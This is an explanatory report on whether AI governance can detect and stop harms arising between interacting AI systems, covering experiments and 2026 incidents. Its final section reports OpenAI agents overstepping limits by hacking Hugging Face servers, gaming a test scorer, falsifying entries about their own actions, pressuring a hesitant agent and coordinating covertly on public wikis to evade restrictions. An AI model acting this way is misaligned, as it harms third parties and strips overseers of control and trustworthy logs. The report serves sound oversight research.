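# Can AI governance see what happens between AI systems? Gaps in monitoring and legal intervention

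## Why checking each AI system separately can miss a harm

AI governance is the laws, standards and company practices that governments and firms use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Most of it deals with one system at a time. A company tests a model before releasing it, a regulator asks for documents about that model, and when something goes wrong, the penalty falls on the firm that built or used the system. This works for harms that come from a single system, such as a scanner that misreads tumours or a hiring program that marks down women. It works less well for harms that appear only when several systems act on each other, because each system may have passed every test on its own.

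Such encounters become more likely as AI systems take actions as well as answer questions. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools over several steps, with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which software runs a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind chatbots, in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out (by sending an email or running code, for example) and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop repeats.

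Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a *multi-agent system*, whether or not they share an owner. They can be linked by messages, by a file that one agent writes and another reads, or by a price that one posts and another matches. Ten running copies of the same agent count as ten agents because each works from its own record of what has happened so far.

A *provider* develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses it in its own work. If a bank answers customers with an agent built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the model's provider and the bank is the deployer. An *interaction risk* is a risk of harm that arises when AI systems act on each other and that may be absent when each system is tested alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is based on the premise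 that a set of individually safe agents does not necessarily make a safe system.

### Two booksellers and a $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a postdoctoral researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went on Amazon to buy the lab an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explains that Amazon let outside sellers set their prices with algorithms that took account of what rivals charged for the same title.

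Eisen watched the two prices climb and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's, according to a passage from Eisen quoted in Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. Both rules make some commercial sense. Profnath's rule slightly undercut its rival. The newsletter AskWoody reported Eisen's guess about the premium, which was that bordeebook did not have the book and relied on its good reputation to make a sale, after which it would buy a copy elsewhere and send it to the buyer.

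Suppose a tester checks each rule against a rival whose price stays at $100. Profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and Bordeebook's sets $127.06. Neither price changes after that, so the tester would see no reason to hold up either program.

Run them against each other and neither price is fixed any more. A full round, in which each seller reprices once, multiplies the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

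and after *n* rounds the price is the starting price times 1.2684 to the power *n*. Ten rounds make that about 10.8. Starting from the $2,198,177.95 that Eisen first saw, ten rounds bring bordeebook's price to within $50 of $23,698,655.93, the highest figure he recorded, so the reported multipliers and the reported prices fit each other very well. The same sum shows how little neglect it takes. A book that starts at $100 passes $2 million on the forty-second round, which at one round a day is six weeks.

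The price grows without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, falls towards zero if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. Bordeebook's 27 per cent premium would have been harmless against a rival that undercut it by more than about 21 per cent, and profnath's rule would have been harmless against almost any seller that did not add a premium. The fault lies in the combination of the two rules, so an examiner who has only one of the programs cannot find it.

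The price peaked on 18 April. The next day, according to AskWoody, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The second figure is again 1.2706 times the first, so bordeebook's rule had apparently not changed, and profnath's correction was enough to bring both prices down.

The case is limited evidence. Neither program was an AI agent; each did one multiplication and did not learn. A check on a single system could also have prevented the problem, since a price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb. But a tester who tried the rule only against a fixed price would have had no reason to ask for a ceiling.

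### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

More capable AI systems can go wrong together in more ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. One copy learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works when everybody follows it. In 40 simulated scenes, the specially trained copies failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31, while copies without the extra training failed in 2. The experiment was small and used a dated model. Hammond and colleagues expect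 such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, except in situations that leave no time to communicate, such as traffic.

Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* to mean any outcome, among agents whose goals only partly overlap, that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In their most everyday example, a personal assistant books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone has one, the restaurants show as full while half their tables are empty, and diners go hungry, including those with assistants. Each assistant has done what its user wanted, so making assistants more obedient to their users would not help.

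*Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition or independent checking. For example, pricing programs at rival petrol stations can keep margins high at drivers' expense, or an AI system can cover for another whose work it is supposed to check. Greater capability may make both collusion and conflict worse, because the agents' own goals are at odds with the result people want.

The booksellers don't fit any of the three types well. Hammond and colleagues cover failures that stem from incompetence or vulnerability separately, in a list of risk factors. One of these factors, "destabilising dynamics", describes the spiral well. Systems that adapt to one another can create a feedback loop that grows out of control. They put the 2010 flash crash in US share trading under the same heading.

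Companies deliberately connect AI agents to each other less often than the literature might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that companies seldom do it. Where a firm does chain several agents together, one usually hands the job to the next, and often only one is active at a time. But agents also come into contact without anyone planning it. Agents working for different staff meet in shared documents, calendars and code, and some customers now send their own agent to a company's service desk.

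There is also a good argument that testing agents individually would catch many of the problems that arise in groups, since many group failures begin as an ordinary error by one agent that the others pass along. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent planned, another executed and a third criticised. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A more reliable planner would help that system, but more reliable programs would not have helped in the case of the fly book, because both programs followed their own rules correctly.

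### How far one organisation can see and reach

If a fault lies between systems, someone has to be able to examine how those systems interact. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute distinguish three settings by how much governance the interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, and it can log every message, test all the agents together, and shut them all down. In principle, it can observe and control the whole system, but the agents may produce more activity than human reviewers can read, and the reasons for a decision may be scattered across many records. Attribution, which means establishing which agents and people caused an outcome, can fail even with perfect logs, because a harm may result from many individually reasonable steps, none of them decisive.

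Even people who control the whole system may be slow to intervene. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 referred in mid-2025 to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the 93 entries. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, until a human stepped in. The organisers could see the file and could have deleted it without any outside company's cooperation.

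Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or the platform's operator sets. A marketplace such as Amazon's is one example. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because they all work within a shared framework.

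Each participant can inspect and stop only its own agents. It does not know how the other side's agent works or what instructions it has, and the two sides' logs stay separate unless someone has built a system to combine them. It cannot test how the agents behave together, because it does not have the other side's agents. It also cannot take back what its agent has already sent to the other side. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. The buyer cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here another firm holds it, so the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

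A shared framework may make it possible to see what its participants cannot see separately. For example, a platform can compare prices across all its sellers, identify price changes that track each other suspiciously closely, and suspend the agents involved. This works only to the extent that the common rules require members to hand over data and authorise someone to act on it.

In *open environments*, agents meet on the public internet and no one governs the whole environment. A company may not be able to tell who owns the agent it is dealing with, whether the same person runs a thousand others, or whether it is an agent at all. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners.

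The company controls only its own agent. It can restrict the agent to a narrow task with few tools and treat every unknown party as hostile. Or it can adopt standards for identity and reputation and deal only with others that do the same, but these standards are voluntary and the registries needed to support them barely exist yet. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and Reid and colleagues consider it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying to interrupt it.

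A company can also be wrong about which setting it is in. A firm that built its service agent for human customers may think it governs the whole system. But once a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes a participant that the firm neither chose nor controls.

### Three questions for every case

The settings describe what an organisation is able to do. Law and contract determine what it must do and what it may do, and these can differ from what it is able to do. For example, a company may see a problem that it has no duty to report, or be required to report something it has no way of seeing. Each of the following cases therefore raises the same three questions about what an organisation is able, required and allowed to do.

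- **Could anyone see the interaction?** Seeing one participant's half of it is not enough. Someone needs a record of what the systems did to each other, in order.
- **Was anyone obliged to look, or to tell?** Someone may notice a problem by luck or out of curiosity, and may then keep quiet about it.
- **Could anyone lawfully stop it?** Switching off one's own agent is usually easy. Halting other people's, or a whole market, takes a power that a contract or a statute has to supply.

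The fly book is an easy case to begin with. Both prices were public, and Eisen's lab came across them as a customer, with no duty to look for them or report them. Either seller could change its own price, and because the loop had only two members, one change was enough to end it. Amazon could presumably have taken both listings down, but in AskWoody's account the booksellers broke the loop.

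## Experiments: what tests of single models fail to predict

The booksellers' programs were so simple that anyone who knew both rules could predict how they would interact. Nobody can do that with language models, so researchers run groups of them and compare the outcome with what one model does alone. In a laboratory they can read every message and stop a run at any time, which makes it a good place to find out how much a test of one model misses.

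People who say that such tests miss interaction risks may be making any of three claims:

- **New failure:** the group fails in a way that its members do not fail alone.
- **Amplified fault:** the group makes worse a fault that a member already has, and that a good test of that member could have found.
- **Untraceable cause:** nobody can work out afterwards which agent caused the failure.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also separate new failures from amplified ones in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Better tests of single models would reduce amplified failures, but only tests of groups can find new ones. Neither kind of test helps an investigator who has a log but cannot identify who or what was responsible.

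### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents fish from a shared lake. According to the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), GovSim has five agents, each running its own copy of the same model. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

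The agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each takes 12 instead, the stock drops to 40 tons and recovers to 80, then drops to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake scenario and on two others with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a shared river. Each model played each scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource from collapsing for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3 per cent), while most models failed in every run.

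Tests of single models would have warned of the overfishing in GovSim. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch on its own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. The solo scores also closely tracked how long the groups lasted, with an R² of 0.92 (an R² of 1 would mean that solo scores predicted survival time perfectly). GovSim is therefore mainly evidence that groups amplify a tendency to overfish that the models already show alone.

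But the solo test could not show how conversation or a newcomer would affect a group. Among the more successful models, agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more than agents that could. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

Those models are long out of date, but newer work still finds problems in shared-resource games. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) had three recent models write strategies and turn them into code, so games with hundreds of players took little computing to run. The models differed substantially in how well groups of their own strategies did. When players copied whatever strategies earned the most, selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups, and everyone did badly. Inspecting a strategy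 before release can reveal that it is selfish, but whether it takes over depends on which strategies the other players use and how they copy one another.

The distribution of power matters too. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar game in which four agents share a pool of $120. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full. The more unequal their power, the sooner and more often the pool collapsed.

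### A preference that appears on the third turn

A letter-matching game comes closer to showing a new failure. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Both agents in a pair pick a letter from a list. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent remembers its last five rounds and is not told that it belongs to a group.

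The game rewards agreement, and with all four models tested, the groups settled on a single letter. The simplest version offers only two letters, Q and M. Meta's Llama 3.1, asked 10,000 times with no history to go on, chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. A tester would conclude that the model had no preference, yet groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M.

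Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M to how agents respond to failure. An agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, plays M on its third turn 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history returns to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. By the third turn, agents overall choose M 56.3 per cent of the time. An agent that succeeds with a letter almost always plays it again, so this small lead grows until everyone uses M.

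Whether this counts as a new failure depends on how strictly one defines the term. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as system behaviour that cannot be deduced or explained from the behaviour of the system's components. The letter game does not quite qualify, because the way a single agent reacts to particular histories explains the result. A tester could find the bias by feeding one agent those histories, but would have to know which ones to try, and it takes a group to produce them.

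The groups also differed in how easily they could be swayed. Once a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always played the other one. The share needed to flip the group ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) with a Llama 3 model to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Both models had looked unbiased on their first turn.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the conventions emerged at all. The game is well known in social science, so the models may have recognised it from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that contamination is a real concern, but maintains that the group bias and the tipping points come from the agents' interaction. The first-turn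 test missed the preference for M whatever its source, so the dispute matters to safety testers mainly when they generalise from the result. If the models were replaying a familiar game, the result is weaker evidence of how they would behave in situations they have never read about. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the preference they showed, for one letter, is harmless.

### Nine agents and the sepsis patients

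The most direct evidence of a new failure comes from a test of recent models working as a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers asked for a program that catches at least 95 per cent of cases and keeps the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

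No program can meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and treating just 27 of them and discharging everyone else already costs $1,445 per patient. Whoever writes the program has to decide which goal to compromise.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. Each model ran about 30 times in each condition.

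When a team wrote the program, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. Among 28 septic patients, that means 16 or 17 more people sent home. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with the older Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not consistently make worse teams. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. An operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's score, or even from the same team's score on another task.

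To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, because the problem lay outside the module each coder had been told to write. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, although this explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

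Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with one coder who was responsible for its safety and was allowed to change any file.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap in business consulting (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). They based ten client requests on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, including one over discriminatory lending. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters scored the ethics of single agents' proposals at 0.72 on average and groups' proposals at 0.38. Single agents refused more requests, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score, but about 78 per cent of the gap in the automated scores remained when refusals were excluded. In some groups, agents stopped emailing colleagues that had raised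 ethical concerns.

The effect is not universal. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size on the news task. However, Srinivasan and colleagues found large gaps on sepsis with the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two studies organised their teams differently, so the models may not fully explain the different results.

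The sepsis teams had two incompatible goals and gave more weight to the budget. This was arguably not a failure, since some hospitals might make the same choice, but nobody asked the teams to make it. A hospital that tested the single agent and then deployed the team would get a different policy on whom to treat, even with the same model and the same instructions about safety and cost.

### Finding the agent responsible

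When a group of agents fails, its owner will want to know which agent to fix, and an injured party will want to know whom to blame. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer practical questions, often by browsing the web. Three experts read the logs and marked the *decisive error* in each, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. The work took them 84 hours in all, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

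Zhang and colleagues then gave the job to GPT-4o and tried three methods. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it went through the log step by step and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake until one step remained. The table averages the results over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

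| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

Zhang and colleagues' two headline figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent (53.5 per cent), but it found the step less often than guessing did. Going step by step worked best for finding the step (14.2 per cent), though only slightly better than guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

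The methods did better on many failures taken together. In the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. That would help an engineer decide what to repair, but it would not help a court decide who caused a particular loss.

Testing a single agent can't show how hard it is to trace a failure to the agent that caused it, because there is only one candidate. The cause can be an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a website, and still be hard to find once several other agents have built on it.

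GPT-4o is an old model, and better tools exist. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a small model trained specifically for this job beats larger general ones on Zhang and colleagues' test. But more accurate tools will not settle cases in which several mistakes each mattered. Zhang and colleagues always blamed the earliest mistake in such cases, a convention that could be unfair as a rule of liability. *Structural Baselines Matter* cites studies arguing that labeling a single step as the cause often makes no sense. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore offers a test set that includes more than one expert view of the same failure.

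Zhang and colleagues had the full log of every system, but investigators outside the laboratory will often have less. When two companies' agents deal with each other, each company may hold only half of the record. Even a full record might not be enough if agents hid their coordination. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that hidden coordination could look exactly like harmless conversation to someone who reads every message. They are anticipating this threat, and say the kinds of threat they describe are not yet widely observed in practice.

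### Why nobody can test every combination

If groups behave differently from their members, the obvious response is to test groups. An owner with nine agents can do that. For agents that may meet anyone, there are too many possible groups. With *n* types of agent, the number of different pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

so 100 types give 4,950 pairs. They also give 161,700 groups of three and more than 75 million groups of five, before counting groups that contain several copies of one type.

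Running every pair 30 times, about as often as Srinivasan and colleagues ran each of their conditions, would take 148,500 runs. Whenever a developer updated one agent, someone would have to test its 99 pairs again. These tests would cover only one way for each pair to work together. In the sepsis experiment, the same nine copies of a model did well or badly depending on whether one of them was in charge of safety.

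Testers can still learn a lot from a sample. Shen and colleagues randomly sampled 90 organisations, with 3 to 16 agents and various reporting lines, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how the group was organised. If a failure affects 5 per cent of all combinations and the test reliably detects it, a random sample of 90 will miss it only about 1 per cent of the time (0.95^90 ≈ 0.01). If the failure affects one combination in a thousand, that rises to 91 per cent.

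Sampling therefore works well for finding a general tendency but poorly for finding a rare bad match. Its chance of catching the fly book's price spiral would have depended on how many Amazon sellers add a premium to a rival's price. Sampling is also little help in assessing the risk from people who deliberately look for bad combinations, and Shen and colleagues cite research showing that people can misuse models together even when each is safe alone.

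### From simulation to deployment

All of these experiments simplify real conditions. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real shared resources are far more complicated than the ones they simulated, with growth rates that vary and users who want different things. Srinivasan and colleagues built the conflict between safety and cost into their tasks, so their results show how teams resolve such a conflict but not how often one arises in real work.

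Results can also depend on the wording of the instructions. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. A company that included such a sentence would have a much safer system than the benchmark suggests, and one that told its agents to maximise profit might have a less safe one.

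Some of the literature does not test systems. Darius and colleagues, who say research on these risks is only beginning, identify many of them by constructing scenarios, such as trading agents destabilising an electricity market. A scenario can show how a harm might come about, but not how likely it is.

The biggest gap for governance is in testing agents that belong to different owners. In GovSim, the letter game and the Claude teams, each group consisted of copies of one model under the researchers' control, which resembles a company running its own agents. Ashery and colleagues leave groups of different models for future work. Pricing experiments, discussed later, do set rival sellers' programs against each other, but for other dealings between companies, there is still little real-world use of agents to compare a simulation with.

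Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to real conditions while checking whether different kinds of evidence agree. Their advice is for a single organisation that controls all the agents. Two companies could follow it only by agreeing to a joint trial.

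## OpenAI's agents in 2026: who noticed, and who was told

In 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents went wrong twice. In May and June, agents in training or testing filled a German website with notes to each other. In July, another group attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

OpenAI ran all of the agents, so both incidents fall under singular governance, where agents' activity should be easiest to see. The incidents are therefore strong evidence of how much an owner can miss, but weaker evidence about agents that belong to different companies.

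### A notice board for agents

DseWiki is a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking programmers that anyone could edit, though hardly anyone did by 2026. The agents that found it were doing timed web research. They had much less time to answer after the first round, and some got questions that others had already answered, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. An agent could therefore save another agent work by writing its answer on the wiki. The agents also used the wiki to swap advice on cheating and evading OpenAI's restrictions, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

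The software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The first known edits, on 11 May, were tests on a different wiki. Agents started posting on DseWiki on 24 May, and on 2 June a moderator noticed and began clearing up. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. It stopped on 22 June, apart from one last burst on 1 and 2 July.

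The pages looked like spam to the wiki's moderator. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that at the peak the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents were creating about 400. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page nine times with their own list of links, and the moderator restored it each time.

Outside researchers connected the pages with OpenAI only in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three colleagues were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They published their findings on 4 September, the day Reuters broke the story. Their case against OpenAI was circumstantial:

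- About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud servers, which OpenAI often uses.
- Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki on 21 June, and activity fell sharply the next day, according to the German technology site ifun.de in *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*.

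The first two clues are weak on their own because anyone can choose a name that refers to OpenAI, and many companies rent Azure servers. The timing of the visits is stronger evidence. OpenAI confirmed after publication that the agents were its own.

Press reports disagree about how much the agents wrote. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives nearly 17,000 edits and about 18,000 posts, while dpa-AFX and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) place all 18,000 posts on DseWiki. *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, explains most of the difference. The researchers found about 18,000 posts across several public wikis, while Reuters was describing DseWiki alone. If so, nearly 17,000 of the posts were on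 DseWiki, which is consistent with Reuters' figure, and the remaining thousand or so were elsewhere.

None of these figures is a count of agents. The posts carry about 3,700 different names, but the agents named themselves, so one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one.

More sites turned up within days. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by 10 September, an online volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a few posts, and much of the evidence has no independent confirmation. OpenAI had acknowledged agent activity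 only on DseWiki.

### From a message board to an attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, these unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

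Each agent in OpenAI's research environment was supposed to work alone, but agents had been leaving each other notes on a shared internal service since 12 May. Staff came across the notes or their effects three times before the attack.

Around 26 May, an internal team first saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

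The third occasion was an outage on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of the shared service knocked it offline. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it down, tightened access and reported the security flaw to the software's developer. The clean-up also unintentionally erased the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or why the messages mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

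The agents had a new message board the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened on it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack.

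The agents were trying to trick ExploitGym's automatic scorer and looked in Hugging Face's systems for information about how it worked. From 11 to 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. This did not raise their scores, because they already had a way to produce the answers and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the second check they were trying to get past.

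Tests of single models could have found part of the problem, because OpenAI already knew that its models sometimes cheat on tests. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. The agents also pressured each other. OpenAI describes one that paused after recognising that it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

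The incident is weak evidence about the agents that OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls some of them preliminary.

### How long each notice took

The table counts days from the first post on DseWiki and from the first day of the break-in at Hugging Face.

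| | DseWiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 May | 11 July |
| First outsider to notice | Site moderator, 2 June (9 days) | Hugging Face, by 16 July (5 days at most) |
| OpenAI knew | No date given; visits from OpenAI-linked addresses on 21 June (28 days) | 20 July (9 days) |
| OpenAI told the victim | No notice reported | 20 July (9 days) |
| Authorities knew | European Commission, by 7 September (106 days at most) | None mentioned in OpenAI's public notice of 21 July |
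| Public knew | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters (103 days) | 16 July, from Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July, from OpenAI (10 days) |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it connected its agents to the break-in, so almost all of that delay was the time OpenAI took to notice. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

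The earlier warnings make the record look worse. The attack began about 46 days after the internal team saw the message board and 14 days after staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

With DseWiki, the delay seems to have been mainly in telling people. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the story appeared, but the company has not said when it found out. If the visitors of 21 June were OpenAI staff who understood what they were looking at, 75 days passed before the public heard about it, from someone other than OpenAI.

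According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI explains its silence by saying that the incident was similar to other cases of misbehaving models it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting them. It has promised to publish a reporting framework. Four people told Reuters that efforts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

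Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the wiki incident a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputes this, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. A company has less reason to notify anyone about unwanted edits to a public website than about an attempted break-in, so voluntary reporting depends heavily on how the company classifies its own incident.

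### What each party could see

OpenAI had most of the record of the July attack on its own machines, but it was watching for other things. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July responded to network scanning, an outage and unusual use of credentials, which are signs that something is wrong with a computer system. None of them measured whether supposedly separate runs were in contact, although this would have been easy to judge because isolated agents should exchange no messages.

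Someone who read only a sample of runs might have missed the agents on the message board. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 6 per cent, and a reader of ten randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 54 per cent chance of missing all of them (0.94^10 ≈ 0.54). If there were more agents in total, that chance would have been higher.

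The record was hard to use even after the fact. The three outside investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some entries about their own actions, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. An *interaction log* is a record of what agents sent and did to each other that is good enough to reconstruct the sequence. It is only reliable if the agents cannot alter it.

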